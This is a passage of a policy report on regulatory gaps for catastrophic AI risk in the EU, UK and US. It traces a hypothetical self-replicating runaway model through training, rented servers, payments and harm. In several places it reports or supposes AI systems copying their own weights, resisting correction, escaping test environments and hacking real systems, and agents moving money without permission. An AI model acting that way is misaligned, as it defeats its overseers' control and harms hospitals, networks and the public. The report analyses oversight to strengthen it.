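**The EU.** The AI Office has by far the strongest powers of the three receivers. The Act places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the two states. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that a model will reach it. They must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

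Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's code of practice. The code names four systemic risks that they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It also asks them to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, including cases where a model copies out its own weights. The model in the California example might therefore trigger a report in Europe even though nobody was hurt.

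The Commission, acting through the AI Office, can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the developer to reduce a risk. If that is not enough, it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Companies that put models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make those models comply.

These powers depend on the European market. The Commission could keep a model from European customers, but it could not order a company in California to stop training the model or using it internally. A model that a developer uses only internally will often fall outside the Act. The threat of losing a large market may persuade a company to change its plans, but a developer that never intends to sell a model has less to lose.

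Congress has not yet decided which body should take on catastrophic AI risks. Hashim and colleagues describe three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The strongest, the draft SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external use. It would also allow CAISI to limit how quickly a developer's models improve and to require meaningful human oversight. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to take effect.

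### The UK's promised bill

UK regulators that defer to Parliament have been waiting more than two years for legislation. In July 2024 the new Labour government promised to seek legislation on companies developing the most powerful AI models. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a bill would make developers' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the AI Safety Institute into an independent body. The government has still not introduced the bill.

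In autumn 2026 the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), Narayan argued that the UK had already effectively banned superintelligence (AI that surpasses human ability). His reasons were that the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there.

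Copyright law is a weak substitute for a safety law. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, thought Narayan was "overstating the position". Owners may sue a developer that trains on their work without a licence, but copyright law doesn't stop a developer with licences from training a model, however dangerous it is. It also gives British regulators no control over models that companies train abroad.

Some legislators want to go much further. According to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham in September to support a ban on superintelligence proposed by the MP Alex Sobel, and the government answered that this was not the right approach.

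On 30 November, Burnham promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill but announced no bill on frontier models. The cyber bill would bring data centres under security rules and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It could help if a runaway AI system attacked a hospital or a power company, but it would not establish the AI Security Institute in law.

### Who acted on the cryptography warning

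Banks, hospitals and phone companies all use encryption, so a weakness in it could affect every sector at once. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the official US standards for post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers.

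The companies had told the US government before they told the public, and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) then briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Ollie Whitehouse, the centre's chief technical officer, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and agreed there was no immediate threat.

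Security agencies also led the public response. On 2 December the NSA called for the move to post-quantum encryption to speed up immediately. The same day it joined the federal cybersecurity agency and the White House cyber office in saying there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the mixed messages confused even cybersecurity experts. Part of the confusion came from separate papers that Anthropic had published on 30 November, which described theoretical weaknesses in some post-quantum methods. Only the unpublished findings concern encryption in use today, as Johnson (2026) explains in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*.

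UK financial regulators also moved quickly. On 1 December Katharine Braddick, head of the Prudential Regulation Authority, told MPs that regulators were concerned about recent cryptographic research. Regulators urged banks and insurers to make contingency plans, according to Business Quarter's *Regulators urge banks to prepare for encryption risks* (2026). The next day, at the first meeting of its Systemic Resilience Council, the Bank of England pressed lenders to upgrade their encryption faster, according to Business Quarter's *Bank presses lenders to accelerate encryption upgrades* (2026).

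It is hard to know how much the secret findings influenced the regulators. Braddick commented after Anthropic published its papers but before the NSA issued its notice. Clancy (2026), in *Bank of England warns UK firms to act now on quantum security*, had already reported on 30 November that the Bank was urging firms to act quickly. Either way, this was recasting again, because the regulators asked the banks to upgrade and asked nothing of the developers.

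Caputo and colleagues and Johnson mention no response from a US bank, health or telecoms regulator, though one may have acted privately. A lack of power does not obviously excuse the bank supervisors. *Is the U.S. Banking System Ready for a Post-Quantum Future?* (Meghji, 2026) argued in September that the hardest encryption deadline for US banks was coming from foreign supervisors and the payment messaging network SWIFT. Three of Meghji's four proposed fixes needed no new statutory authority.

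The informal system worked fairly well in one respect, since defenders got a warning before the methods became public. But probably no AI safety law required that warning. The discovery had injured nobody and involved no known deception by a model, so it does not appear to be a critical safety incident under California law. The RAISE Act was not yet in force, and the EU's main duties apply to models on its market, which these were not. A less cooperative developer might have kept the findings to itself.

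Secrecy also limits what a sector regulator can do with the warning. A bank supervisor who does not know which algorithms are weak, or how weak, cannot easily decide which systems a bank should replace first. The National Cyber Security Centre has kept its timetable, under which organisations upgrade their priority systems by 2031 and finish by 2035. Anthropic and OpenAI, which found the weaknesses, plan to move their systems in the first half of 2027, so a bank that follows the official timetable could upgrade its priority systems about four years after them.

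On 3 December Martin Moloney, a senior official at the Financial Stability Board, admitted that it was "not obvious or clear how we get to where we need to". He said making banks hold more capital was not necessarily the right protection against cyberattacks, and governments treat cyber risk as a national security issue on which they may disagree. The Jerusalem Post's *Global finance watchdogs struggle to mitigate growing cyber risks, official warn* reports that he expected national cybersecurity centres to play an important role. The UK's centre can advise banks and AI developers but has no power to give them orders.

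## Which parts of an AI catastrophe no agency covers

Officials learned of the cryptography flaws because two companies chose to tell them, and regulators could then press banks they already supervised. But an accident with an AI model may start at a company that no agency supervises, or spread before any agency hears about it. Tracing one imagined accident shows who could and could not act at each point.

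### Four kinds of gap

A coverage gap can have four causes, which need different remedies.

| Gap | What is missing | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No power | No agency can give the necessary order | No UK regulator can tell a developer to stop a training run | A new law |
| Late power | An agency can respond only once the harm reaches a firm it regulates | A telecoms regulator can investigate a carrier that a runaway model has disrupted, but not the developer that lost control of it | A power that starts earlier |
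| No information | An agency could act but does not learn of the danger in time | The Commerce Department can restrict a model's export but may never see the developer's internal test results | A duty to report, or a right to inspect |
| No capacity | An agency has the power and the information but lacks the staff, tools or plan to use them | A supervisor receives a model's test results and employs nobody who can interpret them | Money, staff and practice |

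A government that mistakes one gap for another can spend money without closing either. For example, more funding for the UK's AI Security Institute would increase its capacity but would not give it the power to stop a model. The gaps also reinforce each other, because an agency with no power over developers has little reason to hire people who understand frontier models, and without them it may not notice that it needs that power.

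A lack of capacity to respond is easy to overlook because the law can look complete. The UK's AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament on 12 October that the government was "taking the first steps" towards deciding how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). Ministers with ample legal powers could still lose days working out who should use them.

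### A model that copies itself

Anthropic warned in October that AI models may soon replicate on their own, according to Euronews' *Anthropic warns AI models will soon self-replicate on their own* (2026). A Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026), adds that even fairly small models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could replicate, though they had difficulty completing every step.

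Suppose an American developer accidentally loses control of a model that can do this, with no foreign state involved. Copies end up on rented servers in the US and the UK, and eventually they disrupt hospitals and phone networks. The police could perhaps seize servers under a warrant if they suspected a crime, but this section is about what regulators and ministers could do.

No sector regulator in either country has authority over AI training. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, could at least study the industry. Section 6(b) of its statute lets it demand confidential business information for such a study without accusing anyone of wrongdoing, as the Institute for Law & AI explains. But a study would probably take months and could not stop the training. In 2024 the Institute saw little sign that the Commission wanted a broader role in AI safety.

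The president could also revive the reporting duty that President Biden created under the Defense Production Act. That duty took about three months to start the first time. The Act is temporary, and the renewal in force when the Institute wrote its survey ran only to September 2025, so reviving the duty would depend on a later extension by Congress.

Officials would also have to know which companies to ask. Caputo explains that when progress needs huge training runs, officials can identify the few large companies doing them by tracking chips and energy use. That would become harder if more companies reached the frontier without such runs.

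In the UK, the AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists and tests models by agreement. Narayan told Parliament that officials had spent several weeks working with developers and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. Officials would not have needed to do this if the institute had a legal right to see the models.

Agencies' powers change little when the developer's staff start using the finished model. An "is informed" letter from the Commerce Department could take effect immediately, but it would apply only to foreign staff. California would receive risk summaries but couldn't order any changes. The UK institute would still need an invitation.

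A cloud company could switch off copies of an AI running on its rented servers if it knew where they were. US officials have mostly treated cloud companies as a way for foreigners to get computing power. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud companies to verify the identities of foreign customers and report any transaction with a foreign entity that could lead to the training of a powerful model usable for malicious cyber activity.

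The department took a similar approach to exports of advanced chips. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, exporters must describe how the buyer checks its customers and list intended remote users in certain countries. Neither set of checks would clearly catch an American model running by accident on an American company's servers. The president's emergency powers over networks also fit this case badly, because the power over cables requires a war or the threat of one.

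The UK may soon have a more suitable power. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would classify data centres as an essential service and put them under the network security rules that already apply to health, energy and drinking water. Under the government's *Power to direct regulated entities*, a minister could order a regulated organisation to take "necessary and proportionate action" against an imminent or live threat to national security. For a data centre, this could presumably include isolating a customer's servers.

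The bill is not law yet. The House of Lords is due to consider it again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Parts of it will take longer to come into force. The UK government's *Power to direct regulators* describes a companion power that needs secondary legislation after the bill passes.

The bill's reporting duties would help less at this stage. A data centre operator would have to notify its regulator within 24 hours of becoming aware of a qualifying incident and send a fuller report within 72 hours. These duties would also cover significant security incidents that have not yet disrupted a service, but an operator whose equipment is working normally may not know it has anything to report. The operator of a small data centre might have no duty to report. In August, Baroness Kidron proposed letting Ofcom bring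 a data centre of any size into scope if an incident there would be likely to significantly affect the economy or daily life, according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).

In September, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported that some peers had called for a more direct remedy, emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems.

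Somebody has to pay for rented computing, so the fourth stage involves banks and payment companies. Supervisors in both countries have strong powers over these firms. After Mythos, the UK authorities took about five weeks to issue a joint statement, but a bank that already knew which account to freeze could act within hours. The supervisors' main problem would be knowing what to look for, because they would depend on the developer, a cloud company or a security agency to tell them.

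The US president could go further and prohibit transactions involving foreigners under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but only if the threat comes largely from abroad. An accident at an American company probably wouldn't qualify.

Once hospitals and phone networks are in trouble, many agencies can act, but their orders would go to the organisations harmed. Ofcom can enforce carriers' security duties, and other UK regulators can do the same for hospitals and energy companies. In the US, the health department can set conditions for hospitals in federal programmes, and the FDA can deal with the makers of affected medical devices. The FCC can do less because in 2025 it withdrew the general security duty it had placed on carriers.

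| Stage | Who could act, and on whom | Power | How soon | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, US | Federal Trade Commission, on the developer | Demand for information | Months | No power to stop training |
| Training, UK | AI Security Institute, on developers that agree | None; voluntary testing | When the developer allows it | No power |
| Internal use, US | Commerce Department, on the developer | Is-informed letter, covering foreign staff only | At once, if it knows of the danger | No power over use by Americans; little information |
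| Internal use, UK | AI Security Institute, on developers that agree | None; voluntary testing | When the developer allows it | No power |
| Rented servers, US | President, on owners of communications equipment | Emergency powers over networks, on a doubtful reading | Days, if courts allowed it | No clear power |
| Rented servers, UK | Ministers, on network providers through Ofcom, and on data centres once the bill is in force | Communications Act 2003; direction under the bill | Days for networks; not yet available for data centres | Little information |
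| Payment, US | Bank supervisors, on banks | Supervision of banks' controls | Weeks for new guidance | No information |
| Payment, UK | FCA and Bank of England, on banks and payment firms | Resilience and money-laundering rules | Weeks for new guidance | No information |
| Harm, US | Health department, FDA and FCC, on hospitals, device makers and carriers | Funding conditions, device law and some network rules | Days for advice, months for a new rule | Late power |
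| Harm, UK | Ofcom and other sector regulators, on carriers and essential services | Network and telecoms security duties | Days after the first report | Late power |

### Where the powers sit

Sector regulators have most of their powers in the last two stages. During training and internal use, only the Commerce Department, which is not a sector regulator, could quickly give the developer an order. A single order could do the most good in these early stages, because the model is still on one company's computers. Later there may be copies in several countries, and helping a hospital recover would not remove them.

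Legislators often create this pattern deliberately. When MPs asked why the cyber bill did not cover more of the economy, a minister answered that its scope was "tight" because it focused on essential services whose failure threatens life (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate*). This is a reasonable way to use regulators' limited time, but it means deciding what to cover by starting with the possible victims.

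Defensive work also tends to attract resources because officials can count its results. In two UK pilot programmes, government experts used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities across 18 departments, and Narayan announced an urgent extension. Those repairs would make an attack by a runaway model less damaging, but they would not help the developer keep control of the model.

The gap in coverage is widest when the danger begins with the AI developer, and narrower when it begins with someone using the model. If a bank's own AI agent goes wrong, the bank's supervisor can act early because it has powers over how the bank uses the agent. If a person uses a model's advice to make a pathogen, the rules on laboratories and dangerous samples may stop them before anyone is infected.

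Powers that take effect late can also prevent some harm. Cutting off payments might stop copies from spreading, and a hospital with good backups might face a week of disruption instead of a disaster. Someone who expects runaway models to be slow and easy to spot could reasonably think these powers are enough. They would be much less reassuring if copies could spread within hours, since regulators would need days or weeks to agree on a response.

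The UK might soon gain some influence over the earlier stages. In October, Narayan said the government was considering how the cyber bill could better address loss of control, including by having near misses identified and reported. A near miss such as an escape that hurts nobody may be the best warning a regulator will get, and California's reporting law might not cover it.

A week later the government tabled an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as understanding how AI cyber incidents happen and preventing repeats, with secondary legislation and an industry consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the new clause as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. On that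 reading, the UK could get its first legal right to information from developers during training and internal use. If the powers only cover investigating incidents, officials would mostly learn about a model after something had gone wrong. How far the powers reach will depend largely on the secondary legislation.

Congress is at an earlier stage. At a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents on 30 September, witnesses were still discussing which policies lawmakers should pursue, according to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

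### What 684 federal documents discuss

In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much attention the US government pays to different risks. They used 684 federal documents about AI, including bills, laws, executive orders and agency guidance. The last major activity on each document, such as its proposal or enactment, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026.

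A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored how each document covered 24 AI risks and 14 sectors of the economy. A risk or sector got the lowest score if the document did not mention it, the middle score if the document gave it no more than a few sentences, and the top score if the document explicitly described measures to govern it. Hung and colleagues used these scores to calculate breadth, the share of all 684 documents that mention a subject, and depth, the share of those mentions that got the top score.

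| Risk or sector | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Documents that cover it in detail | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 48.5% | 73 | 22.0% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 | 32.5% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16.4% | 48 | 42.9% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 | 26.3% |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1.3% | 1 | 11.1% |
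| National security (sector) | 415 | 60.7% | 282 | 68.0% |
| Health care and social assistance (sector) | 170 | 24.9% | 67 | 39.4% |
| Finance and insurance (sector) | 93 | 13.6% | 36 | 38.7% |

"AI pursuing its own goals" is the closest match to loss of control, and only ten documents covered it in detail. That count may understate how much attention autonomous replication received, because the definition of dangerous capabilities also includes "self-proliferation". Multi-agent risks, which arise when several AI systems interact, would matter in an accident involving many copies of an AI system.

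The researchers then compared the documents with the opinions of 272 experts, who had rated how vulnerable each sector was to each risk on a scale from 1 to 5. They converted each rating to a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracted the share of documents on that risk that mentioned the sector. For example, if a sector has the top rating, which converts to 1, and appears in 20% of the documents on a risk, as finance does for fraud, the difference is 0.8.

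Finance had the largest overall mismatch on this measure. The experts' median rating for it was "extremely vulnerable" for 17 of the 24 risks, but finance appeared in under 30% of the documents on any broad area of risk. When the researchers also considered depth, finance and health care had the largest mismatches.

These scores are useful only for ranking sectors. Most ratings were fairly high and no sector could appear in every document, so the method shows a shortfall almost everywhere. It also gives a bill that never passed the same weight as a law or a major executive order. An earlier project compared language models with human reviewers on only six documents before using Claude for the full set.

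The omission of general laws matters most for finance and health care. Both sectors have many rules that apply to AI without mentioning it, such as banks' duty to avoid unsafe practices, so a low count does not mean they are unprotected. A document can also discuss a danger at length without giving anyone power over it, so a high count would not prove that the sectors were safe. The January cutoff also excludes the reaction to Mythos, the export order against Anthropic and the OCC's framework for examiners.

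The study is therefore better evidence of which risks get attention than of how well people are protected from them. Hung and colleagues found that risks similar to those already regulated, such as privacy and system security, tended to be mentioned more often and were more likely to come with practical detail. Risks got less coverage when the harm was complex or indirect, or when nobody was clearly responsible, much as Buzbee's theory of the regulatory commons would predict.

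They also worried that laws take too long to pass compared with the pace of AI development. Several of the laws took more than a year to go from proposal to enactment, and one took 664 days. By comparison, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 less than 100 days after GPT-5.

### How recasting can hide a gap

Familiar risks may get more attention partly because agencies recast new dangers as problems they already handle. An agency may deal well with the part of a new danger that resembles its usual work, and accurately describe what it did, but others can mistake that work for proof that the whole danger is under control.

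Three regulators could each truthfully tell a minister that they are dealing with loss of control, even though none of them could order a developer to stop using a model that had begun to resist correction. The bank supervisor could point to its stress test, the telecoms regulator to carriers' security duties, and the medical device regulator to its checks on AI agents. The minister could then record loss of control as a risk with three agencies working on it.

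*Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a paper from the Dubai Financial Services Authority, shows how naturally such gaps arise. Its foreword gives the central question for financial regulators as whether AI systems' capabilities "could materially affect critical financial services". That is the right question for a financial regulator, and the paper addresses real problems such as limiting what agents have permission to do. But the regulator would have little reason to act on a model that had escaped its developer and not yet affected a financial service.

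Counting documents does not show which parts of an AI catastrophe no agency covers. If a bank regulator published detailed guidance on AI agents that ignore instructions, Hung and colleagues' method could count it as another document covering AI that pursues its own goals, even if every duty in the guidance fell on banks.

Agencies should keep recasting AI dangers to fit their mandates, even though this leaves a gap, because otherwise they would often leave the danger out and banks and hospitals would be less prepared. Agencies could make the gap easier to see by stating which stage of an accident their rules address and whom the rules bind. The FDA partly does this when it explains that it would test a finished medical product and not the underlying model alone.

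The UK's cyber bill could create the same confusion on a larger scale. If ministers add loss of control to the bill but place duties only on hospitals, utilities and data centres, a future government could truthfully say that Parliament had legislated on loss of control, even though AI developers would have no new duties.

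## Whether agencies should stretch their mandates or wait for new law

The UK's cyber bill is not law yet, and no US agency has clear power to stop a training run. For now, an agency worried about an AI developer can interpret an old statute broadly enough to cover the developer, or keep to its usual work and wait for the legislature to act. If the legislature acts, it must decide whether to give existing agencies more power or create a regulator for frontier AI.

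### The case for stretching

Supporters of stretching mandates argue that a dangerous AI model may arrive before a new law does. In *Taking Further Agency Action on AI*, a 2024 review of unused powers by the Center for American Progress and Governing for Impact, Dobbs-Allsopp, Shaw and colleagues contrasted powers that agencies could use immediately with legislation that "may take years to draft, pass, and implement". They thought Congress had largely failed to act on technology for 30 years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also worries in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move too slowly, but he concludes that Congress should pass a new law.

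The danger may not be so close. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, said that concern about AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Legislatures can also act, as California, New York and the EU have done. But after a law passes, putting it into effect can take more time. The Institute for Law & AI assumes that building institutions able to govern transformative AI will take years. The UK's oversight of technology suppliers to banks started slowly, years after the Act that allowed it.

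Supporters also argue that existing powers can address at least part of the danger. The 2024 review is the most detailed case for this. It covers the White House, the labor and education departments, and the housing and financial regulators, and lists what each could do about AI under specific powers. Dobbs-Allsopp and colleagues offered their proposals as a starting point for discussion and accepted that some might not be worth pursuing.

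The review is better evidence for using undisputed powers than for stretching doubtful ones. Its overview covers harms from using AI, such as biased decisions on loans and housing, but not loss of control or AI-assisted weapons. The review also predates the end of *Chevron* deference and lacks an analysis of litigation risk, which Dobbs-Allsopp and colleagues called "a necessary precursor to action".

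Some older powers apply more directly to developers. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets US bank supervisors examine outside companies that perform certain services for banks. If a bank relied on a developer's model for such a service, supervisors might ask how the developer secures the model and what happens if it fails. They could not plausibly use the Act to halt the training of the next model. The further an agency moves from the product or customer its statute covers, the less suitable its powers become. The Commerce Department's June order, for example, was aimed at foreign users but cut off everyone.

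Partial protection can still be worth having, but an order that only withdraws a model from public use does not restrict the developer's internal use.

The last premise is that a court or a later official can lift an order that wrongly restricts a harmless model, but nobody can undo a catastrophe. Suppose an order costs society $1 billion and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The order breaks even if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in a thousand, because 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion. The benefit depends on how much the order lowers that chance, and an order that fits the risk badly might lower it by almost nothing, even if the catastrophe is fairly likely.

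Wrongful orders are also harder to undo than this premise implies. Even the brief June order led one customer to sue over the damage to its business, and the effects of a defeat in court can last much longer. The FDA waited nine years for Congress to reverse its loss over tobacco. If a court ruled that export law does not cover access to models, a later administration could not use that law to restrict access to a far more dangerous model.

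Supporters of stretching mandates can reply that a power no agency dares to use also does little good, and that a defeat in court may eventually lead Congress to act, as it did on tobacco. A sensible compromise is for agencies to save doubtful readings of their statutes for short, narrow orders backed by evidence, which a judge is more likely to accept.

Stretched powers can also be used selectively or in secret. In August 2026 the Center for American Progress, which had helped to list unused powers two years earlier, criticised the administration for controlling the release of frontier models without public rules. It gave hypothetical examples of abuse. Officials could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a model as a "trusted partner" while denying it to the Democrats, or approve one company's model and hold back a competitor's. The think tank accepted that the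 action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Its criticism is compatible with the 2024 review, which called for feedback and further research before agencies acted. But if an agency establishes a broad reading of its powers in good faith, officials with worse motives can use that reading too.

Another worry is that legislators will feel less pressure to act if an agency appears to be handling the danger. The June order does not seem to have had this effect. Members of Congress questioned it, and by August there were two early bills on frontier models, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, though recent hacking incidents involving rogue models may have prompted them more than the order did. Voluntary promises might reduce the pressure more than agency action does. On 29 September the leading developers signed an accord at the White House to police themselves. *Top AI builders are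 telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) found no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei first called for a slowdown.

### The case for staying within the mandate

Officials who refuse to stretch a statute can argue on democratic grounds that elected legislators should decide how much risk society accepts from AI and what it should give up to reduce that risk. The Center for American Progress similarly argues that no president should have sole control over the release of frontier models.

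Critics of this view argue that legislators often choose broad words so that agencies can deal with dangers nobody has foreseen. A legislature that has passed nothing on AI has not necessarily decided that agencies should stay out of it. Judges have to settle this disagreement statute by statute, and recent US rulings have mostly favoured the narrower reading.

Predictability is another reason for restraint. Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, reports that AI executives who had backed President Trump's deregulation were calling the government's ad hoc crackdown worse than anything President Biden had proposed. These executives have an obvious interest in lighter rules, but uncertainty can hurt safety too, because a developer cannot prepare for an order if it does not know what would trigger one. However, having no rules at all is also predictable, and it leaves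 the public bearing the risk.

Agencies also know their own industries best. The OCC's November framework tells bank examiners how to evaluate AI in lending, payments and fraud detection, which are areas they understand. Judging a frontier developer requires different expertise. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that outside evaluators work within developers and assess them continuously. They would check how a company monitors its own AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and how well its models are aligned (whether they behave as intended).

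Few sector regulators employ people who could do this, though bank examiners have used the method, since they already work inside large companies and read their files. If an agency always waits to act until it has the expertise, it may never acquire it.

The main weakness of restraint is that every agency can conclude that its mandate doesn't cover a risk. Each may be right, but then no agency acts. This resembles Buzbee's regulatory commons, except that here the agencies may actually lack the power to act.

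An agency can reduce this problem without stretching its mandate by publicly naming the dangers it cannot reach and the body that should act on them. It would then be deferring on those dangers rather than omitting them. Dobbs-Allsopp and colleagues encouraged agencies to finally submit the list of their powers over AI that the White House requested in 2020, and argued that knowing the limits of old statutes helps Congress decide what new ones need. A company could quote the agency's denial of authority in court, as happened in the tobacco case, but the agency can limit this risk by disclaiming only the powers it clearly lacks.

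### More powers for sector agencies

If the legislature does act, it could build on existing agencies. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, made an early proposal of this kind in *A comprehensive and distributed approach to AI regulation*, published in August 2023. He wanted Congress to give federal agencies new powers to demand data and documents about algorithms that help make important decisions about people, for example in hiring or education. Each agency could also write binding rules for the most important types of these algorithms within the field it already regulates.

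This approach assumes that AI's risks differ so much between sectors that the agencies that know each sector should set the rules. That is convincing for a hiring tool and a medical device, which need different tests, but less so for a general-purpose model used in both sectors, because several agencies might examine the same model with small teams and different questions. A shared group of specialists could avoid some of that duplication.

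The powers Engler proposes would help most when the danger begins with a model's users. If banks' AI agents started moving money without permission, for example, a bank regulator could use these powers to get records of what the agents had done and set limits for every bank that used similar ones. But if a developer lost control of a model on its own servers, the accident might not involve a loan, job application or patient, and would then fall outside every agency's field. Engler designed his proposal for consequential decisions about people, so Congress would need something else for training runs.

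### Amodei's plan for frontier developers

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposes putting the duties on frontier developers and argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on their choices. For example, whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well the developer can see what the model is doing, and whether the developer is willing or required to hold it back. Amodei considers a complete halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but he thinks companies need to slow down.

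His plan has five principles and would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, as Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains:

- **Risk assessments.** Developers would assess the risks each time they started training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** The government or licensed outside testers would examine models and could block both their release and internal training.
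- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders with access like an employee's would work inside the companies, much as bank supervisors do.
- **A speed limit.** Developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
- **Pacing.** Developers could not train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

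Amodei had already called in June for mandatory testing for four dangers, including loss of control and AI that automates its own research, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* added that transparency alone was "no longer sufficient". Under that earlier framework, developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The November plan focuses more on the period before release, when sector agencies have almost no power.

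Anthropic has voluntarily adopted weaker versions of some of these rules. It postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next generation of models from November until at least January. It will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Amodei described this wait as an experiment. It is far shorter than the one he wants the law to require, probably because a company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals. That supports his argument that only a law can make every company comply.

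A legally required wait would not bind developers abroad. Amodei estimates that US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A wait of two to three months could use up between a sixth and a half of that lead if it delayed every new model by the full period. The actual loss would probably be smaller, since developers could keep using their older models for research, but the possible loss explains why Amodei also wants tighter export controls on China.

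It is less clear who would enforce the plan. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei suggested giving the Commerce Department's testing centre the power to decide when a pause is warranted. The centre is poorly equipped for this, so Congress would have to give it staff and money as well as authority.

OpenAI's rival blueprint has a similar problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the blueprint describes how federal law would override state law in far more detail than how to measure models, set thresholds or assess compliance. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, but his plan also depends on somebody deciding when one model is much more capable than another.

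### The charge of "regulatory capture"

Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would make regulation benefit the companies it is supposed to control. He reasoned that big developers with one family of models could afford the fixed costs of testing and auditing, but the many businesses that build small custom models could not.

Sacks had made the charge before, claiming that Anthropic had a strategy "based on fear-mongering" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the claim "perplexing". Some people on the left also distrust the companies' motives. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) thinks the government should regulate AI but should not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

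The most direct answer to Sacks is that the duties Amodei proposes would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most businesses with small custom models would be exempt. Amodei had also answered the general charge in August, before he published this plan. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that the effect of regulation "really depends" on what it consists of, and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies.

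However, VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards. Exempting these models from a law would leave part of the danger unaddressed, but covering them would open the law to Sacks's objection.

A rule can both help Anthropic and reduce risk, so the charge of capture does not show that the plan is bad, but it is a reason to check who sets the thresholds and who chooses the testers. Anthropic's June framework included a system for rating and assigning evaluators to keep companies from picking the most lenient one.

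*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks prefers product liability to an approval regime. Liability lets developers find their own ways to prevent harm, and they would know more about their models than a regulator. But a court can make a company pay only after someone has been harmed, and no company could pay in full for a catastrophe whose damages exceeded its assets. The EU's strict product liability rules start on 9 December and should provide some evidence about how liability affects ordinary harms from AI.

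### Where the sides part

Much of the disagreement is about how soon the danger will come. Johnson reports that in the summer of 2026 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped internal test environments, and that some hacked real-world systems while trying to complete a task. Many Anthropic and OpenAI staff think it is no longer safe to release the strongest models the two companies have in-house, according to VandeHei and Allen.

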